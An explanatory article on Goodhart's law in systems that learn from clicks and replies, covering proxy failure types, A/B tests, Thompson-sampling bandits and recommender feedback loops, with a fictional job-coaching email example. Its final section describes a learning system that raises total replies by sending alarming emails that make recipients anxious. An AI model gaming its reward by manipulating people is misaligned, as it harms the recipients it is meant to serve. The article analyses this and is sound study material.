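# Goodhart's law in systems that learn from clicks and replies

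## What does it mean for a system to optimise reply rate?

Many online services decide what to send or show people by learning from earlier responses. An email tool may favour the subject lines that drew the most replies, and a search engine or news feed may rank higher whatever drew the most clicks. Such a service is an *adaptive system*, which changes its output according to the responses it receives. The response is seldom the *target outcome*, the result people ultimately care about. A charity that writes to people wants its messages to help them, but measuring whether a message helped is slow, expensive or difficult. The reply is a *proxy*, an easily measured quantity that stands in for the target outcome. *Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure tends to become less useful once people make it a target.

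Reply rate is the share of emails that get a reply. A system optimises reply rate when it picks its next emails to raise that share.

### One email, from delivery to result

Suppose a service emails job seekers an offer of free coaching. (The service and all its numbers are fictional.) The email reaches a job seeker, who opens it, may click through to a page about the coaches, and may write back. A coach answers, they agree on a time, and the session takes place. The job seeker then rewrites their CV and may find a job some months later. Even then, the email is responsible only for jobs that people would not have found without it. The difference in outcomes between making a change and not making it is the change's *treatment effect*.

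Software logs the early steps automatically and at almost no cost. *Understand email open and click tracking* (2026), a help page from the marketing software company HubSpot, describes the method. Each tracked email contains an invisible one-pixel image, and HubSpot records an open when the image loads. HubSpot also rewrites the links so that each click passes through a tracking address before reaching the real page. The log can be wrong. If a mail program blocks images, HubSpot misses the open, while a preview pane can trigger one as the recipient scrolls past. When somebody forwards the email, HubSpot may credit the second reader's clicks to the first. Even with these errors, the log has no counterpart for advice quality, since nobody keeps a comparable record of whether the coach's advice was any good.

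Replies also come quickly. In *Evolution of Conversations in the Age of Email Overload*, Kooti, Aiello and colleagues (2015) studied two million Yahoo Mail users and found that half of all replies came within 47 minutes and more than 90% within a day. The most common delay was two minutes. These were pairs of people who had each replied to the other at least five times, so strangers may well take longer to answer a bulk offer. But even a reply that took a week would arrive long before anyone knew whether the offer had led to a job.

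Replies are also frequent enough to reveal differences between messages quickly. Suppose the coaching service sends each of two versions to 1,000 people, with reply rates of 4% and 9%. It can expect 40 replies to one and 90 to the other. Chance typically moves that difference by about 11 (one standard error), so a gap of 50 is clear within days. Now suppose the service counts jobs instead, and 200 in every 1,000 job seekers would find work that season whatever they received. If one version adds five to that number and the other adds two, chance moves the difference by about 18, far more than the gap of three. The service would need about 144,000 people per version for the gap to reach even two standard errors, and it would have to wait until the end of the season to count the jobs.

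*GenRec* (Li, Houthooft et al., 2026) describes a recommendation model at Netflix that learns from events such as long plays and strong explicit feedback. The model's stated aim is "long-term member utility", which the paper itself calls a proxy for satisfaction and retention. So there can be several proxies between what a system learns from and what its owners want.

### What the system learns from

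A learning system's *reward* is the number it learns to increase. The reward could in principle be the target outcome, but for the reasons above it is usually a proxy.

The simplest way to learn from responses is an *A/B test*, an experiment that assigns people at random to two versions and compares their results. Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020) show why random assignment matters in *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of their textbook on A/B tests. Users of Microsoft's Office 365 who see more error messages cancel their subscriptions less often, because heavy users run into more errors and are also less likely to leave. In an A/B test, chance decides who gets which version, so each version gets about equal numbers of heavy users, and any difference in results beyond luck comes from the version.

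A test of this kind ends when somebody reads the results and picks a winner. A *bandit*, named after the slot machine, is an algorithm that keeps testing several options while sending more traffic to those that have earned more reward. *Deep Contextual Multi-armed Bandits* (Collier and Urdiales Llorens, 2018) describes one under development at HubSpot to choose the best time of day to send an email. The bandit's actions are the possible send times, and its context is made up of features of the email, such as the sender's time zone. The reward is 1 if the email "converts", meaning that the recipient opens it, clicks on it or replies to it, and 0 otherwise.

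A neural network learns from past emails to estimate P(r | a, x), the probability of reward r given action a (the send time) and context x. The system observes the reward only for the time it chose. An email sent at nine in the morning gives no direct evidence of how it would have done at four in the afternoon. The system therefore has to send some emails at times that look worse, in case they turn out better (*exploration*), instead of always using the best time so far (*exploitation*).

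By that definition, the reward is 1 whether the recipient opens the email and deletes it, writes back to say thank you, or writes back to demand that the sender stop. Collier and Urdiales Llorens report experiments on simulated tasks, which do not show whether anyone's email improved. In one task, the algorithm decides whether to eat mushrooms drawn from a dataset of 8,124, some edible and some poisonous. It earned 252 points less reward than a player with perfect knowledge would have, while a simpler bandit that acted at random 5% of the time earned 1,718 less. This is good evidence that the method is effective at earning reward, however the reward is defined.

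HubSpot's current product uses only the steps that come before a reply. According to HubSpot's *Optimize marketing email send time* (2026), the software calculates each contact's best send time from their opens and clicks over the past 90 days, excluding opens it classes as bot activity.

Sending an email at a badly chosen hour does limited harm, since the recipient gets the same words either way. Other tools affect which words the recipient gets. Instantly's *A/Z Testing*, a help page for a program that runs email campaigns, explains how a sender can write up to 26 variants of an email and let the software switch off the weaker ones. The sender first picks the "winning metric", which can be reply rate, click rate or open rate. Instantly's analytics also report positive replies, meetings booked and deals won for each variant, but the sender can't choose any of these as the winning metric.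 A sender who wants to use them has to check the results and switch off the weaker variants by hand.

### Whose outcome counts

When people say that an email campaign worked, they may have any of three target outcomes in mind. The recipient may have benefited, as when the job seeker gets coaching worth having. The sender may have met its goal, which for the coaching service might be full appointment books or clients who later pay for more sessions. Or the campaign may have helped the long-term business of the platform, the company behind the email software, which needs senders to keep subscribing.

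The interests of the recipient, the sender and the platform often align, and a campaign that annoys everybody will probably hurt all three in time. But their interests can also differ. A job seeker who finds work after one session has benefited about as much as anyone could hope, and no longer has a reason to open the service's emails. The sender and the platform see only a contact who has stopped responding. An email that persuades people to take a course they do not need benefits the sender but harms the recipients. Software that shows senders a high reply rate may sell well for quite a while, whatever the replies contain.

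An organisation that runs many tests needs one rule for declaring a winner. Kohavi, Tang and Xu call this the *overall evaluation criterion* (OEC), a single measure, often a weighted mix, that a team can read during the experiment, ideally within a week or two, and that the organisation believes drives its long-term goals. A two-week test cannot check that belief. Kohavi, Tang and Xu reject profit as an OEC because a company can increase it now by raising prices but be worse off later. Revenue alone is also unsuitable for a search engine, which could earn more by filling its pages with ads. A new layout for ad headlines raised revenue at Microsoft's search engine Bing by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States, and counted as a success partly because the main measures of user experience had not dropped significantly. Kohavi, Tang and Xu describe click-through rate, the share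 of viewers who click, as "too gameable".

The textbook recommends a *guardrail metric* for harms that no gain should offset. This is a measure that must not worsen while the team improves something else. The textbook compares it to passenger safety on a cruise ship, which nobody should trade for better food.

All of this is advice to the platform about its own goals. Bing's OEC includes sessions per user, a measure of how often people come back. Returning users matter to Microsoft, and their return is also some indirect evidence that the search engine served them. In email, the software company's goals are further from the recipient's interests, because the recipient is not its customer.

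### Two subject lines

The coaching service tries two versions of its email. Version A has a plain subject line. Version B's subject line is "Re: your application", which a job seeker could easily mistake for an employer's answer. In this example, a *useful reply* is one that leads to a coaching session the recipient is glad to have had.

Version A gets a 4% reply rate, three quarters of its replies are useful, and 0.2% of recipients unsubscribe. Version B gets a 9% reply rate, but only 15% of its replies are useful, and 1.5% of recipients unsubscribe. With 100,000 emails of each version, the service gets:

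| | Version A | Version B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replies | 4,000 | 9,000 |
| Useful replies | 3,000 | 1,350 |
| Other replies | 1,000 | 7,650 |
| Unsubscribes | 200 | 1,500 |

B gets more than twice as many replies as A, so a system rewarded for replies will settle on B. By that measure B is the right choice, and a larger test would only confirm it. But for every 100,000 emails sent as B instead of A, the service gets 1,650 fewer useful replies and 1,300 more unsubscribes. Its staff also have 7,650 other messages to deal with, presumably many of them from people asking which application the email is about. For B to match A, a third of its replies would have to be useful.

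The reply has also become a worse measure. Under A, a reply has a 75% chance of being useful. Someone relying on A's record would expect 6,750 of the 9,000 replies under B to be useful, but only 1,350 are. Replies still carry some information, since a person who never replies under B certainly gets no session. A reply can therefore still be a good sign about one recipient compared with another, even when a change that produces more replies leaves recipients as a group worse off.

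### Where Goodhart's law comes from

The law is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who worked at the Bank of England. In 1971 the UK's monetary authorities adopted a new approach to managing money and credit. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, a paper that first appeared in 1975, called the experience "troublesome and at times unhappy". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, quote his original formulation as saying that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He had in mind economic regularities that central bankers estimate from past data and then try to use to guide policy.

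The best-known version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) attribute this wording to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern rather than Goodhart. She popularised it in a 1997 article on audit in British universities, following a 1996 reformulation by Keith Hoskin. Manheim and Garrabrant note that Campbell's law arguably came before Goodhart's. It holds that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it.

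Their own, more precise definition is that a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They describe four ways this can happen. Such a collapse need not do any harm, and Majka and El-Mhamdi formally distinguish harmful collapses from harmless ones. They write G for the goal and M for the proxy, and treat optimisation as selection, keeping only the cases where M exceeds some threshold m and then raising m. The distinction depends on the average of G among the remaining cases, E[G | M > m].

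- With no Goodhart effect, M stays informative about G all the way up, and the average of G approaches its maximum.
- In the benign case the correlation between M and G fades to zero, yet the average of G still approaches its maximum.
- In the weak case the average of G stays below some level short of its maximum, however high M goes.
- In the strong case the average of G falls to its minimum.

Strathern's sentence fits both the benign case and the strong one, because M stops being a good measure in both, but only the strong case is disastrous for the goal. The coaching service's two versions are far too few to show where a trend would end, but moving from A to B raised the reply rate and lowered the benefit to recipients. The service would have seen the same reply rates, 4% and 9%, even if B's replies had been as useful as A's.

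## Why does a good proxy fail once it is optimised?

The coaching service's version B drew worse replies because its subject line misled people, but a proxy can also fail when nobody is misled. Manheim and Garrabrant describe four mechanisms of failure (regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial) and note that several often operate together. Regressional failure usually only makes a result disappointing, but the other three can leave people worse off than no optimisation would have.

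### Winners that were partly lucky

Regressional failure requires only an imperfect measurement. Manheim and Garrabrant model the proxy M as the goal G plus a random error. Picking the option with the highest M therefore selects partly for a high G and partly for a large positive error.

Suppose the coaching service tests 50 honest subject lines. Their true reply rates, meaning the rates they would get if the service sent them to everyone, average 5% with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The service tries each line on 475 people, so chance also moves each measured rate by about 1 point. Let g be a line's true lead over the average, e the error in measuring it, and m = g + e the measured lead. If g and e are independent and follow normal distributions (bell curves), the expected true lead of a line is:

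E[g | m] = m × Var(g) / (Var(g) + Var(e))

The fraction is the covariance of g and m divided by the variance of m. The covariance equals Var(g) because the error e is independent of g. In this example g and e have equal variances, so Var(m) is twice Var(g) and the fraction is one half. Symmetry gives the same answer, since g and e have the same distribution and the expected value of each, given their sum, is therefore half of that sum.

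The measured rates have a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41 points, and the highest of 50 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. The winning line should therefore measure about 3.2 points above the mean, for a reply rate of 8.2%. Half of that difference is luck, so the service should expect a rate of about 6.6% when it sends the line to everybody.

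Testing more subject lines increases both the winner's luck and its real gain. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) uses the same model to show that, for large N, the measured lead of the best of N candidates grows in proportion to √(2 ln N). A share ρ² of that lead is real, where ρ is the correlation between proxy and target, and the rest is noise. With 1,000 subject lines instead of 50, the expected measured lead rises from 3.2 to 4.6 points and the real lead from 1.6 to 2.3. The gap between the two widens, but the winner is a better subject line and still the best choice the service could make from its data. Partly for this reason, the blog post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* doubts that Goodhart's law was originally about regressional failure.

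The reassuring part of this result depends on the errors being normally distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies the same sum of goal and error, and finds only a very weak Goodhart effect when the errors are normal. But some errors have a heavier tail, meaning extreme values are more common. If the error follows a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores.

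Suppose the coaching service's software has a fault that, in one test out of 50 on average, counts out-of-office messages as replies and adds 20 points to the measured rate. There is a 64% chance that the fault inflates the rate for at least one of the 50 lines. If it inflates exactly one, that line will almost certainly win whatever its quality, so its expected true lead is zero.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves a general version for a proxy that is the sum of a true value V and an independent error X. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the value's, then E[V | X + V ≥ t] approaches the average E[V] as the threshold t rises. Selecting for very high scores then yields no more true value, on average, than picking at random. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) finds that optimisation stays useful when the true value has the heavier tail. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the independence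 assumption and find that when both tails are light, dependence between value and error does not change the nature of the effect.

### Ten emails a week

Extremal failure happens when optimisation pushes a proxy outside the range in which people observed its relationship to the goal. Suppose the coaching service also lets its software choose n, the number of emails each person gets per week, and that 100 recipients together send 4n − 0.2n² replies a week. Suppose too that the emails' value to those recipients, minus the nuisance of receiving them, is 3n − 0.5n² in arbitrary units.

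| Emails a week | Replies | Value to recipients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 7.2 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 10.2 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 16.8 | 0 |
| 10 | 20.0 | −20.0 |

Both quantities rise until n = 3, where value peaks. Replies keep rising until n = 10. Software with weekly replies as its reward will settle on ten emails a week, at which point the recipients would be much better off with none. (Reply rate would be a safer reward here. It is 4 − 0.2n per 100 emails, which falls from the start, so the software would send one email a week and forgo some value.)

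A service that had tried only one, two and three emails a week would have had little warning. Over those three settings, the correlation between replies and value is 0.97. A straight line fitted to them predicts a value of about 7.7 at 20 replies, but the true value is −20.

Manheim and Garrabrant call this version *model insufficiency*. It happens when somebody uses a formula that is accurate enough in the familiar range but too simple outside it. Their example is a machine-learning model that leaves out higher-order terms because they are small in the observed data. In the coaching example, the squared term lowers the value by only 0.5 at one email a week, but by 50 at ten.

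In their other version, *change in regime*, the relationship between the proxy and the goal changes beyond some boundary. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so the link between measured wind and damage changes at that point. In email, the boundary might be the volume at which a mail provider starts sending the service's messages to spam.

### Errors and loyal users

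Two things can rise and fall together because a third thing causes both. In Office 365, people who use the product heavily see more errors and are also more likely to stay, because heavy use leads to both. Kohavi (2016), in *Online Controlled Experiments*, a talk on A/B testing at Microsoft, points out that deliberately showing people more errors would not make them stay.

Some invented numbers show how strong the illusion can be. A product has 1,000 heavy users, of whom 80% see an error in a given month and 5% leave. It also has 1,000 light users, of whom 20% see an error and 25% leave. Within each group, errors make no difference to who leaves. Of the 1,000 people who saw an error, 90 leave (40 heavy users and 50 light ones). Of the 1,000 who saw none, 210 leave. An analyst who compares 9% with 21% might conclude that errors build loyalty. But if the company shows everybody an error, 300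 of its 2,000 users will still leave, or more if the errors annoy people.

In this example, the number of errors someone has seen is a good way to find loyal users, and it fails only when the company tries to use errors to make users loyal. Kohavi warns about a more tempting version of the mistake, in which a team notices that users of its feature leave less often and concludes that the feature makes them stay.

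Causal failure, in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense, happens when an intervention breaks the link between proxy and goal. The intervention can act on a cause that the two share. If motivated job seekers both answer emails and find work, the coaching service could write only to the most motivated. Many of them would reply and many would find jobs, but because their motivation would differ so little, a reply would be weaker evidence than before that someone will find work. The intervention can also act on a step between the goal and the proxy. If good advice makes people grateful, and grateful people write back, a gift voucher would produce grateful replies without any advice. Or the service can change the proxy directly, such as by adding a button that sends a ready-made reply with one tap.

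Spotify's "like" button is an example of a proxy that a team can change directly. In *When Proxy Metrics Break*, a 2026 post on Spotify's experimentation blog, Schultzberg explains that the company's long-term goal is often retention, which takes months to measure. Likes are a natural proxy, because someone who likes a song probably means to come back to it. But a team can also get more likes by making the button bigger, putting it somewhere more prominent or adding an animation that nudges people to press it. Schultzberg has seen teams ship changes that raised a proxy by 20% and later find that the long-term metric had barely moved.

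This is an experienced practitioner's recollection, without sample sizes or retention figures, so it is weaker evidence than a published experiment. It also shows wasted effort more than harm, although Schultzberg thinks retention could fall if people return to a library cluttered with songs they do not love. He contrasts the bigger button with a better recommendation algorithm, which would also raise likes, but because it recommended better music.

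### When other people respond to the metric

In adversarial failure, someone else with their own goals learns what the metric rewards. In 1902, French officials in Hanoi, fearing plague, offered a reward for dead rats. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) describes what followed. As the corpses piled up, the officials switched to paying one cent for each tail. Rats without tails soon appeared around the city, perhaps because people had let them go to breed, and some residents began to farm rats. When the scheme ended, the farmers released their now worthless animals and the rat population surged.

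Manheim and Garrabrant call this type a *cobra effect*, after a similar, possibly legendary story about a British bounty on cobras in India. The person in charge of the metric offers an incentive, and other people find a way to earn it without advancing the original goal.

The coaching service could create a cobra effect by paying freelance writers £1 per reply. For every 1,000 emails, a writer earns £40 with the honest version A and £90 with the misleading version B. The service gets 30 useful replies from A and 13.5 from B, so switching from A to B raises its cost per useful reply from £1.33 to £6.67. Writers can cause this without wishing the service any harm. Creators who write clickbait for a news feed have much the same incentive.

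An incentive isn't always necessary. In the type that Manheim and Garrabrant name after Campbell's law, the other party knows how the organisation will select and makes its own selection first. They model the organisation's metric as M = G + X, where G is the goal and X is unrelated to it. Suppose a broker who rents out mailing lists knows that the coaching service will keep the lists with the highest reply rates. The broker can fill a list with people who answer almost any email. Those people have a high X, so the service will keep the list, although they may not be looking for a job.

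*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad a category to be very useful. John and colleagues similarly argue that in both the causal and adversarial cases, somebody's action changes the world and so breaks the correlation, and it matters little who acts. They call these control problems, and call the regressional and extremal cases inference problems, in which the world stays the same and the optimiser draws a wrong conclusion about it.

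### What more data can fix

Extra data helps most with inference problems, and even then only if it is the right kind. If the coaching service tries each of its 50 subject lines on 4,750 people instead of 475, the variance of the measurement error falls by 90%. The winner should then lose, on average, 9% (1/11) of its measured lead instead of half.

Writing to more people only makes the measured reply rate more accurate. Suppose a line's true lead in replies is the sum of two independent parts, the help it offers and the curiosity it arouses, and that both vary equally across lines. On average, half of the winner's lead will then come from curiosity, however many people the service writes to. This is why Manheim and Garrabrant say that regressional failure "cannot be avoided" with an inexact metric. The blog post *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* accepts that it is unavoidable in unconstrained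 optimisation, but argues that regressional and extremal failures are mistakes of over-optimisation, which people should be able to avoid.

In the emails-per-week problem, the service needs to measure both value and replies at the volumes its software might choose. A very large trial at one, two and three emails a week could show that value is levelling off, but not that a spam filter takes effect at seven.

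More observations of the same kind would not resolve the errors case. With two million users instead of 2,000, the analyst would still find 9% and 21%, but with more confidence. An experiment that showed extra errors to a random half of users would settle the question, as long as the company counted how many users left from each half. Even a complete understanding of cause and effect isn't always enough, because the intervention can change the system. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a planner who uses a model of wind speeds to place windmills, and builds so many that they slow the wind.

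Data goes out of date when a system faces adversaries. Reply rates from before the coaching service paid its writers reflect how people wrote when they had nothing to gain from a trick. Once the service learns to spot "Re:" subject lines, its writers have a reason to find another trick.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that a positive correlation between a proxy and a target in past data does not show that the policy with the highest expected proxy value also has the highest expected target value. People therefore need to validate a proxy under the same selection pressures and interventions that it will guide.

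### Proxies that cause the target

Schultzberg accepts that, in principle, optimising a proxy should work if a change affects retention through that proxy, but he says teams can rarely confirm that the conditions hold. The proxy has to carry essentially all of the change's effect on the outcome, and its relationship to the outcome has to hold across contexts and across the whole range in which the team will push it. For example, a listener's first liked songs may bring them back to Spotify, while likes beyond the first few hundred may add nothing.

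The coaching service's emails show how hard these conditions are to meet. Suppose that coaching sessions help people and that every session starts with a reply, so replies do cause the benefit. Version B still brought in more replies but fewer useful ones. Most replies to B came from people who did not want a session, so they did not have the effect that replies to A had. B also made more people unsubscribe, a harm that did not come from the replies. And if the coaches had time for only 3,000 sessions, extra replies would have been useless even from people who wanted a session. Statisticians use the term "surrogate paradox" for cases where a treatment improves a proxy that is itself good for the outcome but still makes the outcome worse.

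Some changes come much closer to meeting the conditions. Suppose many recipients of version A want a session but can't find out how to ask for one. A more visible reply button would help them, and nearly all of its benefit would come through the replies. This is almost the same design change as Spotify's bigger "like" button, but here the recipients already want what the reply leads to.

### Is failure inevitable?

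In the subtitle of their article, John and colleagues call proxy failure "an inherent risk in goal-oriented systems", and their examples range from school tests to addiction and peacocks' tails. They argue that a proxy will tend to drift away from the goal when people or things gain from scoring well on it and there are ways to raise it that don't serve the goal. This can happen without anyone cheating, since selection can favour whatever scores well. They also propose that the more complex a system is, the less likely it is that the same actions are best for both proxy and goal, but they call this a hypothesis that still needs rigorous testing.

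They say this pressure "does not guarantee failure". Some proxies stay correlated with the goal because nobody can fake them. Others become inflated but still rank people correctly, as exam grades could if every student's rose by the same amount. Sometimes the correlation weakens, but the organisation can tolerate it.

In a commentary published with the article, Kapeller and colleagues, who study the sociology of science, pointed out that many proxies are poor from the start, without any feedback making them worse. John and colleagues accepted the point in their reply and separated *open* failure, in which the proxy was never good enough, from *closed* failure, in which optimising the proxy makes it worse. Relying more on the proxy may still help in an open failure but tends to make matters worse in a closed one. Version B is a closed failure, because a reply was a good sign until the service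 began choosing subject lines by the number of replies.

The psychologist Fernández-Dols blamed the goals, arguing that aims such as justice or safety are too abstract for any measure to capture. In Hanoi, he said, counting tails mattered less than the impossible project of rebuilding France in the tropics. John and colleagues replied that this goes too far, since an imperfect measure can still help people approach an ideal they will never fully reach. Fernández-Dols's objection has less force for the coaching service, because whether someone was glad of a session takes work to find out but is not especially abstract.

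Another commentator, Burns, suggested that the remedy may be to align goals better instead of finding a better proxy. Doctors can use a short checklist to decide who may be having a heart attack, and it works partly because they want the right answer as much as the hospital does. By the same reasoning, using a reply count would be less risky for the coaching service if its writers cared whether job seekers got help.

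In the biologist Keith Harris's framework, costly signals such as a peacock's long tail can stay reliable if the cost of producing them stays fixed and observers quickly stop responding to inflated ones. If the cost falls fast enough, the signals become inflated. A reply that takes ten minutes to write is a costly signal of interest in coaching, but a one-tap reply button removes nearly all of that effort.

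The strongest constraint on proxy failure that John and colleagues describe is outside pressure. They imagine a company whose sales department judges its staff by the number of phone calls they make. The staff keep their calls short to fit in more, and sales fall. Either the managers notice and change the measure, or the company eventually goes bankrupt. John and colleagues expect proxy failure to last longest where whoever sets the proxy faces little such pressure. The coaching service faces some, because it has to pay people to read the pointless replies, but the company that sells it the email software doesn't have that expense.

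## What does a learning system add to the risk?

The failures described so far can all happen without a learning system. A marketer with a spreadsheet could send 200 copies of each version of the coaching service's email, see 8 replies to A and 18 to B, and choose B. A bandit rewarded for replies would make the same mistake. But the marketer has time to read the replies before deciding, and anyone who read them would soon see why about 15 of the 18 replies to B are not useful. A bandit adjusts the next emails as soon as the latest replies come in, whether or not anybody has read them.

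### How Thompson sampling divides the emails

Many bandits use a method called Thompson sampling. According to *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026), Thompson proposed it in 1933, as the earliest rule for assigning treatments according to earlier patients' results, and the technology industry rediscovered it in the 2000s. *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (2011) sets out the version for yes-or-no results. Applied to replies, it works like this:

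1. The algorithm starts with no opinion about either version and treats every reply rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. In mathematical terms, each version has a Beta(1, 1) distribution.
2. Before each email, it draws one plausible reply rate at random from each version's distribution.
3. It sends the version with the higher draw.
4. A reply adds 1 to the first number in that version's distribution, and a failure to reply adds 1 to the second. As the numbers grow, the distribution narrows around the observed rate.

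Each version's share of the emails therefore equals the probability, given the evidence so far, that it has the highest reply rate. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) gives an example in which three options have shares of about 82%, 0% and 18%, so the system still sometimes tries the third.

After 200 emails of each version with exactly the expected results, A has 8 replies and 192 failures, and B has 18 and 182. Their distributions are Beta(9, 193) and Beta(19, 183). A's has a mean of 4.5% and a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points, while B's has a mean of 9.4% and a standard deviation of 2.0 points. The difference averages 4.95 points with a standard deviation of 2.51, so zero lies 1.97 standard deviations below the mean. A normal approximation then gives B a 97.6% chance of being better. The exact chance that A is better is:

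P(A > B) = Σ C(201, k) × C(201, 27 − k) / C(402, 27), summed over k = 0 to 8, ≈ 0.022

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. So after only 400 emails, the algorithm will send B to about 98% of the next recipients.

### Reminder emails to students

A lead large enough to give one version 98% of the emails only just passes the usual 5% threshold in a standard significance test. If one of two versions leads by only one standard error, Thompson sampling still gives it about 84% of the emails, although two equally good versions would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time.

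*Increasing Students' Engagement to Reminder Emails Through Multi-Armed Bandits* (Yanez, Liut and colleagues, 2022) reports a case of this in a 13-week introductory programming course that began with 1,119 students. Each week the students received an email encouraging them to start their homework early, with one of three subject lines. The first asked students by name when they were going to make a plan, the second said "Action Required", and the third was a plain reminder. The reward was whether the student opened the email.

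The researchers first assigned the lines at random for several weeks. They then kept random assignment for half of the students and used Thompson sampling, updated weekly, for a quarter. The last quarter got a variant that also learned from the random group's results. These are the totals for the first two groups, including the early weeks that they shared:

| Subject line | Random: emails | Random: opened | Thompson: emails | Thompson: opened |
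| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Make a plan | 3,130 | 60.6% | 3,217 | 60.1% |
| 2. Action required | 3,094 | 58.0% | 2,086 | 60.6% |
| 3. Plain reminder | 3,036 | 58.5% | 1,825 | 60.4% |

After correction for multiple comparisons, no two lines differed significantly in any group. Thompson sampling still heavily favoured the first line for weeks, and that line ended with the lowest open rate of the three in that group. The mixed variant, which the researchers had designed to keep exploring, kept favouring the first line for even longer.

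If the three lines were equally good, this favouritism did the students no harm, but it left the instructors with less data on the other two. *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference* (2026) explains that this problem is worst when several options tie for best. The algorithm loses no reward by favouring any of them, but the number of emails each one gets depends on the results, and ordinary confidence intervals may be wrong. The random half of the class therefore provides the best evidence about the lines. Yanez and colleagues also saw signs that the best line changed from week to week, whereas Thompson sampling assumes that each option's true rate is constant.

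The instructors wanted students to start their homework earlier, but the researchers found no significant link between opening the emails and starting earlier. Students who opened the emails seemed to attempt more homework, though conscientious students might do both anyway.

### Committing before the outcome arrives

Suppose the coaching service sends 2,000 emails a day after its first 400, and recipients take two weeks to have a session and say whether it helped. Before the service has any evidence from those sessions, Thompson sampling will have sent B to at least 27,000 more people. Compared with sending them A, the service will have lost about 450 useful replies and gained about 350 unsubscribes.

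Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025), in *Impatient Bandits*, studied this problem using Spotify listening records. They simulated bandits that recommended 200 podcasts to find the ones that listeners would return to on the most days over 60 days. One bandit learned only from whether the listener came back the day after discovering the show. Its *regret*, the reward it lost by not always choosing the best show, never levelled off, even though next-day return seems a sensible proxy. A bandit that waited for the 60-day results did about as badly until day 60 and then improved.

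Waiting stopped helping when the researchers replaced the oldest show with a new one every day. Over 340 simulated days, the bandit that waited for the 60-day result did no better than the one with the next-day proxy, because a show was often gone by the time its result arrived. A third bandit predicted the 60-day result from each day's listening as it came in, and had less than half the regret of either. This method is now part of Spotify's podcast recommendations. It depended on records of how listening to earlier shows had developed, which a service with a new kind of message would not have. Returning to a podcast for 60 days is also still engagement, even if it is closer to satisfaction than returning once.

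### More options than anyone reads

A person who writes ten subject lines has read all ten, but software can combine subject lines, openings and offers into thousands of emails, and a language model can write more. If one candidate in 100 is misleading in the way B is, a batch of 10 has about a 10% chance of containing at least one, while a batch of 500 has a 99% chance. If misleading lines also get the most replies, a bandit will tend to find them.

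*Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (Lee, Samson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind at Meta. A language model rewrites emails written by people, and a second model, trained on past A/B tests, ranks the rewrites. People review the top-ranked ones, and Thompson sampling then tests them on real recipients. In a trial with 5.1 million recipients, the system tested 10 emails written by people and 40 refined by AI. The best AI-refined email had a 45.1% higher open rate than the best human-written one.

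The email that the ranking model rated highest came 43rd out of 50 in the live test, so the test was essential. But it measured only opens, so it could correct only mistakes about which emails people would open. Lee and colleagues do not report what recipients did afterwards, so we can't tell whether the winning email was more useful or merely more intriguing. The human review is a safeguard, but the reviewers saw only the candidates that the ranking model had put forward.

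### Learning from data it helped to create

Once B has 98% of the traffic, only about 45 of the service's 2,000 daily emails are version A, and they get fewer than two replies a day. If A improved, or people grew tired of B, evidence of the change would accumulate slowly.

The choice of email also affects who stays on the list. Suppose half of 10,000 recipients reply to email B 16% of the time and never unsubscribe, while the other half reply 2% of the time and have a 3% chance of unsubscribing after each email. The first email gets a 9% reply rate. After ten emails, about 1,300 people from the second half have left, and the next email gets a 10.1% reply rate, although nobody has become more interested in coaching. The number of replies has fallen from 900 to about 870, but a service that tracks only the reply rate will record an improvement while its audience shrinks.

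A field experiment on a large Chinese short-video platform suggests how far the effects of a small change can spread through such a *feedback loop*, in which a system learns from responses to its own choices. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a one-week campaign from 2022 in which 28 celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers to go to sleep. For a random tenth of users, the platform ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. until one had appeared in the user's feed. In a sample of 200,000 users, 18.5% of the treated group and 2.3% of the control group received a reminder.

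Late-night use rose by 14.75% in the treated group, although the campaign was meant to reduce it, and overall engagement stayed higher for weeks after the boost ended. Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content to learn that they liked it. The campaign supplied the missing data, and the recommender then showed those users more of that content.

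Because the platform chose the treated users at random, the experiment is good evidence that the campaign caused the rise. The explanation for the rise is less certain, because it relies on changes in what the feeds contained and on which users responded most, and the effect is surprisingly large for a single boosted video. If the explanation is right, the learner succeeded by the platform's standards, since it found videos people wanted to watch, but it also undid a campaign meant to help them sleep.

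### Changing the recipient

A learner can also get more reward by making people easier to please or to provoke. Suppose two alarming emails about the job market each get replies from only 2% of recipients, but leave them so anxious that 9% reply to each ordinary email afterwards. Over ten weeks, version A, with a 4% reply rate, would get 40 replies from every 100 people. Two alarming emails followed by eight ordinary ones would get 4 + 72 = 76. A bandit that scores each email by its own replies would drop the alarming ones, because 2% is less than 4%, but a system that plans for total replies over ten weeks would get more by sending them.

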